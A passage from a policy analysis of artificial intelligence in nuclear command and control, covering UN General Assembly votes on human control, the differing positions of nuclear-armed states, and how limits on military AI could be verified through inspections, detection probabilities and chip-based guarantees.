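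The Assembly's demand goes further than the usual promise to keep a human in charge of launching, because NC3 also includes early warning. A government that let software decide whether a warning was genuine, but left the launch to its president, would keep the usual promise but arguably not meet the demand. The resolution does not define control or oversight, which RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects to be the main difficulty in putting it into practice.

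The Assembly also left unclear which states should publish policies. It addressed that request to "nuclear-weapon states", a term the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, although its demand for human control covers them too.

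The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states voted against. The table gives the reasons RSIS attributes to each government, with a dash where RSIS reports none.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
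| United States | Against | The text does not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel | Against | – |
| North Korea | Against | – |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other states that the NPT recognises |
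| India | Abstained | – |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignores risks outside NC3, and differences in how states manage NC3 and what they disclose |

The United States, Britain and France describe the text correctly in their objection. The text's preamble mentions opportunities to use AI for verification and disarmament, but none to use it for better warning. However, a state could want better warning software and still agree to keep humans in control of it.

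Britain and France are the most puzzling opponents, because they voted against a demand close to what they say they already do. The resolution's preamble cites their own policy of keeping humans in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which covers the information leaders receive as well as the launch order. RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to avoid the expectations about their conduct that even a non-binding resolution can create.

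The disarmament language in Resolution 80/23 may also have reduced its support. On the same day, 119 states supported a resolution promoting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, almost the same number as supported 80/23. A resolution on military AI in general, which does not call for nuclear disarmament, received 167 votes.

The Assembly was due to discuss AI in nuclear command again in autumn 2026. India spoke about it in October, but press accounts of the session's votes on other weapons do not mention a second vote on it. This omission is weak evidence that no vote took place, because the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, deals with dozens of texts a year.

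### Pakistan's proposals

Among nuclear-armed states, Pakistan has published the proposals that deal most directly with an AI gap. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it warns that using AI for surveillance and data analysis can give a state "a false sense of confidence" when it considers a counterforce strike or an attack on a rival's second-strike capability. Pakistan argues that an Indian government might wrongly believe it could find Pakistan's launchers. It does not concede that India could find them, since admitting this would weaken Pakistan's own deterrent.

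Pakistan proposes that the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, set up a group to negotiate measures such as:

- a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data or to target NC3
- restraint in deploying and using AI capabilities that could lead to pre-emptive strikes

The commitment to human control would change little between India and Pakistan, because neither has said it wants a machine to launch its weapons. The ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications would help Pakistan more, although a victim would struggle to prove that the intruder had used AI. Restraint on capabilities that encourage pre-emption would help most, but Pakistan does not say which capabilities it means. If these include software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images, India would have to restrict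 a tool it also wants for watching China.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, which Pakistan says protects every state's vital security interests. Consensus also gives every member a veto, so India could block a limit on its sensors and Pakistan could block a rule that put it at a disadvantage. The Conference has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996, partly because Pakistan has blocked talks on fissile material. Pakistan's choice of forum therefore protects it from rules it opposes but is unlikely to produce limits on India soon.

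In addition to work in the Conference, Pakistan wants the UN Disarmament Commission to write guidelines on confidence-building measures and the Secretary-General to report regularly on new military AI capabilities. It also suggests that states might eventually negotiate a UN register of military AI applications. It favours a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war.

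After years of UN talks, the proposed ban on autonomous weapons made little progress in 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement reached in November, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding. According to 72news, a Russian regional site that cites the newspaper Vzglyad, states put off the discussion until 2028.

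Pakistan also wants the main work to happen inside the United Nations. It accepts that outside initiatives can build political will, but says they lack universal participation and formal legitimacy. The best known of these initiatives are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In a statement to the First Committee in autumn 2025, Pakistan said that "fragmented or exclusive arrangements risk deepening global divides". It also complained there that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and dual-capable missiles against another, evidently referring to India's operations in May 2025.

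These papers also help to explain why Pakistan abstained on resolution 80/23, even though it supports human control over nuclear weapons and urges other states to promise it. The resolution does not address India's conventional sensors and weapons, which worry Pakistan more than an automated Indian launch. It would also encourage states to disclose more about how they run their nuclear command, and disclosure is riskier for a state with a small arsenal and a stronger neighbour.

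### India's objection to regional limits

India accepted the principle of human control in its statement to the First Committee on 19 October 2026. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), the Indian delegate Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Like most such promises, this one covers only the launch decision, not the rest of NC3, so it is compatible with India's abstention a year earlier.

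Tewari also said that India was prepared to turn its policy of no first use into a multilateral legal commitment. India has long asked other states to take their missiles off high alert. Both proposals would reduce the danger of a hasty launch, but neither would affect India's ability to search for Pakistani launchers. Pakistan would also give up much more than India by promising no first use, because it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first to offset India's larger conventional forces.

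India is much less willing to accept limits that apply only to South Asia. In November 2026, the First Committee voted 180 to 2 for a resolution on regional conventional arms control sponsored by Pakistan and Belarus, with only India and Israel opposed. PTI's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) reports that the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi mocked the assumption that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders" and called the idea of preserving a regional balance unrealistic. The resolution does not concern AI, but India's objections would apply equally to a regional limit on military AI.

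Bedi did not name China in the remarks PTI quotes, but the objection fits India's position between China and Pakistan, since a balance limited to South Asia would leave China free to build up its forces. Pakistan's resolution also gives militarily stronger states a special responsibility for promoting regional agreements, and in South Asia the stronger state is India.

India does not openly oppose every Pakistani resolution, though. The committee adopted a separate Pakistani resolution on regional confidence-building measures without a vote, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. India could have demanded a vote to register its opposition. It therefore seems more tolerant of measures that reduce misunderstanding than of limits based on a regional balance.

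### China's general support for rules

Chinese officials mostly blame the United States for the lack of arms control. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said Washington was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages". His examples included the Golden Dome missile defence programme and the forward deployment of forces against other nuclear-armed countries (Xinhua, *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA*, 2026).

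A week later, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that the state with the largest nuclear arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions". He appears to have meant the United States, because he contrasted such cuts with pursuing "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", although Russia has the largest arsenal by Kristensen and Korda's count. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of the speech. But China could easily extend the argument to AI by saying that the state with the most computing power, like the state with the most weapons, should act first.

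China asks in general terms for international rules on AI. According to CNews, China called for restrictions and close cooperation at the Security Council in September 2026, while the American representative rejected global governance of AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological superiority.

China has been more cautious about specific texts. It abstained on resolution 80/23 and on a resolution that called for further work towards an instrument on autonomous weapons. Favouring rules in principle is easier for China, because a general speech does not restrict its radars, drones or missiles.

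### American and Russian resistance

In November 2024 the United States voted for a First Committee resolution on AI in the military domain, which was approved by 165 votes to 2. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists Russia and North Korea as the two opponents. But a year later, the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a similar text.

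The 2025 text was mild, encouraging states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and providing for a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation nevertheless said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this objection to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and to technology companies' dislike of international controls. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

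The United States led in AI both when it voted yes in 2024 and when it later changed its vote, so a wish to protect its lead does not by itself explain the change. Its government had changed between the two votes.

Russia has opposed both versions of the military AI resolution. Its UN ambassador said that Russia sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, 72news reports. Russia also says that nuclear-weapon states should be the first to discuss nuclear command. If it means only the five that the NPT recognises, its preferred forum would exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In the Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, Pakistan has a veto.

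### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Biden and President Xi agreed on 16 November 2024 that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise does not define human control or cover warning systems and other parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Both governments probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

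The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the same month they took opposite positions at the Security Council. The two are compatible because the United States objects to giving international organisations authority over AI, which direct talks with China do not require.

Other states benefit from some agreements between the United States and China without signing them. If the 2024 promise makes an accidental American or Chinese launch less likely, everyone is safer. Other governments can also copy its short text, and the General Assembly urges them in resolution 80/23 to make similar declarations. Such a declaration may be the easiest first step for states that will not accept inspections.

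States outside the talks between the United States and China cannot influence what the two governments discuss or how they define their terms. The danger Pakistan describes comes from India's conventional forces and the sensors that guide them. Washington and Beijing have much less reason to negotiate about those. If China agreed to limit its satellites to reassure the United States, India might benefit, but Pakistan would gain nothing unless India limited its own satellites too.

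As US allies, Britain and France can raise their concerns in Washington. India and Pakistan have partners, but no ally that would reliably negotiate for them. Russia has the largest nuclear stockpile but would be left out of talks confined to the two leading AI states. It has other ways to reach both, though, as the three presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 showed.

States outside the talks could also face restrictions they did not help to write. For example, the United States and China could agree to keep their most capable cyber models from other governments because each feared where the models might end up, though neither is known to have proposed this. The risk of attacks by third parties would fall, but a lagging state would lose tools it needs to find flaws in its own nuclear command network. Such an agreement would make the two leaders safer but could widen the gap between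 them and everyone else.

### Pressure from non-nuclear states

Almost two-thirds of the 184 UN members without nuclear weapons voted for resolution 80/23. Three voted against it, 41 abstained and 22 did not vote. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties at the time. Even if all of them voted yes, at least 44 other states did too, so support for human control extends well beyond the governments that have joined the treaty.

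At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties to the ban treaty again called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They also warned that using AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase nuclear risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, says that 75 parties attended, along with 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty and 46 observers.

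Speakers at a forum before the conference made a similar argument, warning that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to consider their options and calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The speakers on AI in nuclear weapon systems included Braulio Fausto, a diplomat from Mexico, which proposed resolution 80/23.

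Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite their absence. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for test victims. The timing suggests that the conference may have influenced these decisions, but does not prove it. Both decisions also concern past tests, and a government can compensate people harmed by those tests without changing its current forces.

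Non-nuclear states have some influence over what governments are willing to say publicly. India's statement in October 2026 followed a year with the subject on the Assembly's agenda, although India may have held the same view before. Non-nuclear states have much less influence over what nuclear-armed states build. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step that will be limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

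The rules that most non-nuclear states ask for also do not address Pakistan's fear that a rival could find its weapons. The 118 supporters of resolution 80/23 want to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war or misleading a leader into one, since such a war would kill people in their own countries as well. A rule on human control would not make a lagging state's weapons any harder to find.

### Russia's draft on access to AI

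Russia instead asks for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. Its resolution, which does not cover military uses, mainly supports a new UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern the technology. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

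Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the text would have passed either way. Kommersant and other Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. It also gives 47 abstentions for a trade vote the same day, so it may have used one figure twice. But 47 would bring the number of states voting to 183, which is close to the totals for two other votes that day.

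China and India voted for the draft, according to 72news. Britain and the United States objected to it, but neither argued that poor countries should have less access to AI. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain pointed to its lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were mainly procedural.

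Some developing countries also had reservations, so the vote did not split neatly between states that have AI and states that want it. Mexico voted yes but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because no funding had been secured to help poor countries take part in the next round. Russia's sponsorship may have reduced support. A Chinese resolution that also called for wider access for developing countries had the backing of 140 states in 2024, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

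Russia and North Korea could cite the resolution when they argue that export controls like America's are illegitimate, though it would not override those controls. If the leading states shared AI and nobody limited its military use, Russia and North Korea would lag less, but their smaller rivals would not necessarily be safer.

### Access to AI and voting records

The table compares each state's access to American chips with its votes in the General Assembly on 1 December 2025. The UN account lists only the states that opposed a text or abstained, so any other state either voted in favour or was absent.

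| State | Access to US chips | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Home supply | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | No country licence | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| France | No country licence | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| India | No country licence | Abstained | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
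| Israel | Licence needed unless exempt | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Licence needed | Abstained | In favour or absent | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Licence needed | Abstained | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| Russia | Licence needed | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Licence needed | Against | Against | Against |

Access to chips is a poor predictor of these votes. Three of the four states with easy access voted against the resolution on nuclear command, as did three of the five whose access the United States restricts. The United States and North Korea opposed all three texts, although they are at opposite ends of any ranking by military AI. India and Pakistan voted the same way on all three, despite the gap between them in military AI.

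Having nuclear weapons predicts the vote on nuclear command much better, since no nuclear-armed state supported that resolution and most other states did. It does not explain the votes on military AI in general, which split the nine nuclear-armed states. Governments' attitudes to international organisations seem to matter more for those votes. The clearest evidence is that the United States reversed its position between 2024 and 2025 even though it remained the leading state.

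Lagging states also disagree about how to reduce their disadvantage. They can try to restrain the leader or catch up, but a rule that restrains the leader may later prevent them from catching up. Pakistan mostly asks for restraint, while Russia and North Korea resist limits on military AI and ask for access to the technology. Russia is also at war, so limits on drones or targeting software would hurt its war effort immediately.

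Unequal capability is more useful for predicting which particular limits a state proposes or rejects. Pakistan wants restraint on AI that could encourage a first strike against it. China objects to American missile defences and, with Russia, has promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space, where Golden Dome's interceptors would be. India, which leads Pakistan but lags behind China, rejects limits based on the balance of power within South Asia. In each case the government favours rules that would weaken a rival's advantage more than its own.

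This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on a few states and on public statements that may conceal other motives. But it would explain why the governments' proposals overlap so little. They overlap mainly on human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all endorsed this in some form, and it would restrict very little that any of them now relies on.

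## Verifying limits on military AI among unequal states

In 2024, the United States and China promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. They gave each other no means of checking this and had little need for one. But a state could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on software that finds mobile launchers, so the other side would insist on verification. That verification would have to work between states with very different satellites, chips and arsenals.

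### When cheating does not pay

Verification can deter a state from cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains g if it breaks a limit unnoticed and loses L if the other side catches it, which happens with probability d. Its expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − d)g − dL

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which means:

d ≥ g/(g + L)

If L is 3, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would gain 1, but deterring a state that would gain 9 requires a 75 per cent chance. The table gives the required chance for other illustrative values.

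| Gain from cheating | Loss of 1 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Inequality between the two states affects both what a state gains by cheating and what it loses if caught. Secret tracking software is worth more against 24 launchers than against 300, because it might disarm the smaller force completely. The loss depends on how strongly the victim can respond. If India broke an agreement with Pakistan, Pakistan could withdraw and build more weapons, but it could do little damage to an economy nine times the size of its own. If that reduced India's loss from 3 to 1, the chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 9 would rise from 75 to 90 per cent.

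The victim also has to be willing to respond. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP (2026)). If a government acts on only half of the violations it finds, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, it rises from 25 to 50 per cent. For a gain of 9 and the same loss, even certain detection would not be enough.

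Inspectors are more likely to catch a violation that takes years to carry out. A 20 per cent chance of detection each year becomes 67 per cent over five years, which might be enough for a ban on building interceptors. But a software update might give the cheater its advantage overnight, leaving inspectors little time to detect it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a similar calculation for two blocs that agree to restrain AI development. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing an AI race at 0. In their example, winning is worth 1.5, and an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both blocs. A bloc then benefits from cheating only if it expects at least a 74 per cent chance of winning the race by cheating first. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection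 could keep that chance close to 50 per cent, because the other bloc could respond before it fell far behind.

But their model treats the two blocs as equals. A leading state might have an 80 per cent chance of winning even if its rival detected the violation immediately. Cheating would then be worth 1.08 to the leading state, slightly more than keeping the agreement, so better detection alone could not deter it from cheating.

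### What inspectors could check

The table lists six things an agreement might cover. The entries on weapons draw on Aarne and Petrie, and those on computing power, training and use draw on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The entries on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are inferences from other kinds of inspection.

| What the agreement covers | Method | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness |
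|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip registers, visits to data centres, satellite images | Where large numbers of chips are | Hidden or smuggled chips; what the chips do | Satellites and intelligence available now; no international register |
| Training runs | Records kept by chips, taps on the links between them, repeating part of a run | Whether a declared run took place as described | Small runs and undeclared data centres | Research stage |
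| A model's use | The same records and taps, applied to inputs and outputs | Which model ran, and on what data | The user's purpose; a copy on a few chips | Research stage |
| A weapon's autonomy | Software inspection; a tamper-resistant chip in the weapon | How the weapon is set up that day | A later update or a replacement chip | Speculative |
| Human control in NC3 | Published procedures, interviews, observed exercises | What officers are supposed to do | Secret connections; whether officers really question the machine | Declarations possible now; inspections very sensitive |
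| Launchers and interceptors | Satellites, data exchanges, visits | Number and location | The software that guides them | In use for decades |

States have the most experience verifying limits on launchers and interceptors, but even those checks had gaps. New START did not count stored strategic warheads, short-range nuclear weapons or retired warheads.

A model's use is hard to judge because the same computation can serve attack or defence. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for flaws. The system's owner could use the results to repair it, and an intruder could use them to break in. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a state had run a capable cyber model, but not that it had used the model only to protect its own networks.

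Aarne and Petrie suggest using a chip in drones and other weapons to confirm that a human has to approve an attack. They call the idea "quite speculative". Nobody has worked out how to turn this requirement into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins.

Verifying human control in NC3 raises the same difficulties and a worse security problem. An officer may approve every AI recommendation within seconds, and so have formal control but no real influence. Inspectors might not notice this in an exercise staged for them. They could trace the whole network to look for hidden automatic connections, but a small nuclear power would have good reason to refuse, because they would also learn which links to cut.

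### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control in general is designing inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that they help the inspecting state win a war. If no inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would save money by not arming.

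In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, the second has to rely on spies and satellites. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can still work when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

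Suppose an effort to cheat on the agreement costs almost nothing, has a 10 per cent chance of success, and would bring a gain of 9. To deter it, spies and satellites need a 22 per cent chance of detecting the effort if the agreement saves 3, and an 89 per cent chance if it saves only 1.

In the model, everyone learns at once when the effort succeeds. This assumption is reasonable for a new missile, which a state normally has to test, but not for software. If a state could improve its tracking software and keep the success secret, it could keep benefiting from the agreement, so its rival would need better detection than the formula implies. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states may arm.

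They test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to confirm that Germany remained militarily inferior. The most successful limits of that time covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

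According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in the cases they examined, and the trade-off may not have caused all of it. For example, hostility between the United States and Iraq might have wrecked an agreement even if inspections had revealed nothing useful.

A weaker state often has more to hide. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The terms were equal, but the United States would have gained much more from the photographs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that Soviet security then depended on hiding the country's relative weakness from the Americans.

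### Inspections of small and large arsenals

The same inspection exposes a larger share of a small nuclear power's force than of a large one's. If inspectors learn the location of five launcher sites, each with one launcher, a state with 20 such sites has revealed a quarter of its force, while a state with 400 has revealed just over 1 per cent.

If each hidden launcher has a 5 per cent chance of delivering its warhead, independently of the others, and a revealed launcher has none, the inspection raises the smaller state's chance of delivering no warheads from 36 to 46 per cent. The larger state's chance stays close to zero.

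A state with a small force also has to open a larger share of its sites to give inspectors the same confidence. Suppose two states, one with 20 sites and the other with 400, have each broken the agreement at one site in every 20, and inspectors choose sites at random. To have a 75 per cent chance of visiting at least one offending site, inspectors must see 15 of the smaller state's sites (three-quarters of them) but only 27 of the larger state's (about 7 per cent).

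A small state could reduce the risk of inspections by showing its launchers in their peacetime garrisons. An enemy probably knows those sites already, and crews would leave them in a crisis. This would help verify the number of launchers without exposing their wartime hiding places, though it would not reveal launchers hidden elsewhere. Britain could likewise admit inspectors to a submarine in port, but not on patrol.

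The inspected state might also fear that a leading rival could exploit small pieces of information. For example, a close-up photograph of a launcher could improve the rival's software for finding such launchers in satellite images. Managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive, would reduce this risk but also make violations easier to hide.

### Dual-use technology

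The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that access reveals many things unrelated to the agreement.

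| | Narrow range of uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Aircraft and warships: intrusive inspections are risky but less necessary |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: close inspections are necessary and usually tolerable | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: a "dead zone" for arms control |

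A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. Space systems would also need close inspection, because a net for collecting debris looks much like a weapon for capturing satellites. But many armed forces depend on satellites for other work, so inspections could reveal much more about a country's military. The superpowers failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Vaynman and Volpe find that almost no technology with both of these problems, a category they call the dead zone, has produced an arms control agreement.

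Most military AI seems to belong in that category too. Software that recognises trucks in satellite images may count them at a port or find missile launchers, and it runs on computers that armed forces use for many other purposes. However, Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. Their sample is fairly small, and they had to use their own judgement to classify each technology.

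States could avoid the dead zone by limiting hardware that AI makes more useful. Interceptor satellites and missile launchers are much easier to recognise than the software that guides them. Limiting this hardware would leave a rival free to improve its image analysis but restrict its ability to act on the results.

### Verification through AI chips

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, examine how states might look inside data centres without stealing each other's models. Inspectors would have to establish that:

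- the work a state declares took place as described
- that work complied with the agreement
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- no large data centre remained hidden

A rational cheater would try to evade the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the cheater would build the data centre, and the overall chance of detection would be little more than 20 per cent.

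Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to tap the links between chips and the other to measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

Several layers of verification can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If two layers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting the same violation, their combined chance is 75 per cent. At that threshold, a state that would gain 9 from an undetected violation and lose 3 if caught would expect to break even. But one well-placed official might be able to both deceive interviewers and tamper with the sensors, in which case the layers would not be independent.

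States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to verify limits on military AI fairly soon. These methods would probably work better in Britain than in North Korea, where an employee would take a much greater risk by talking to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the methods based on chips and attached devices until those methods have undergone substantial further research.

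Some of the components needed for verification exist. In "confidential computing", a chip runs an agreed program on secret data and releases only the result. An inspector could use this to test a model without copying it or showing its owner the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably hack existing versions.

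All six layers are designed for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Their methods might therefore verify an agreement between the United States and China on training frontier models, but Pakistan could not use them to check whether India was using a small model to search for launchers. More work will also escape detection as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues accept this, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while other states prepare defences.

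### Chips with built-in guarantees

In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie propose using AI chips to help with verification. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which could report what the chip had done without revealing the model or data, or could block forbidden work. Even if the chips could be trusted, states would still have to decide what to promise each other.

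A state might secretly alter chips during manufacture so that they gave false reports. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test a random sample of finished chips. If a state has altered 1,000 chips and inspectors examine one chip in every 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

The number of altered chips makes a great difference. The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

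| Altered chips | One in 1,000 inspected | One in 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With a loss of 3, a 63 per cent chance of detection would deter a gain of up to about 5. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance of detection would fall to 39 per cent, enough to deter a gain of up to about 2.

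Sampling works best against large-scale cheating, such as a secret training run. It offers little protection when cheating takes only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from the protected system might require breaking into only one device. A state could also run a small military model on ordinary chips it had bought before the agreement began.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore add a register of chips, random visits to data centres and factories, and checks on the equipment that makes chips. They would probably exempt powerful consumer graphics chips, because they assume intelligence agencies would notice a state buying them in bulk. They concede that proving a government had no secret data centre would be very hard, because it can order companies to falsify their records.

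### Trust in a rival's hardware

A state that accepts a rival's verification chip may suspect that the chip has a back door for spying on the data centre or switching it off. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. A Chinese or Russian official who remembers those suspicions is unlikely to trust an American chip just because an American company publishes its design.

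Two rival blocs could design the chip together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Each could also supply its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an AI chip.

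Each bloc could also build the enclosure for the other's chips, since it would want the enclosure to be hard to open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw might let the supplier disable its rival's computers.

Aarne and Petrie argue that states outside both blocs could trust a device with two processors if the blocs did not collude. If the United States and China led the blocs, Pakistan might be satisfied because it trusts China to look for American back doors. India might worry more, since it distrusts China and is not an American ally. Russia and North Korea might suspect that the United States and China had agreed to watch everyone else. These states would want their own engineers to examine the design and the factory, but the smallest programmes may lack the skills to do so.

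Even experts who examine the chips might not be able to confirm that they match the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors photograph the circuits of sampled chips in great detail and compare them with that design. But Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, argue that present techniques cannot rule out hidden circuits among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. They are writing about instruments for measuring warheads, but ruling out hidden circuits should be at least as hard in an advanced AI chip.

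A guarantee processor could be simpler than the AI chip it monitors, with larger parts that are easier to inspect, but it might then be too slow to follow everything the chip does. Until somebody builds and attacks such a device, the 63 per cent in the sampling example is best read as an upper limit for that test.

### National technical means and shared monitoring

States that do not trust shared hardware can rely on national technical means (their own satellites and other sensors). This avoids inspections but favours the side with better sensors. Suppose a leading state has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation by its rival, while the lagging state has only a 30 per cent chance. If each would lose 3 when caught, the agreement deters the lagging state when undetected cheating would gain it up to 12, but deters the leading state only for gains up to about 1.3. Identical limits would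 therefore give the leading state much less reason to comply.

A lagging state could ask an ally for satellite images or buy them from a company, but either supplier might refuse in a crisis.

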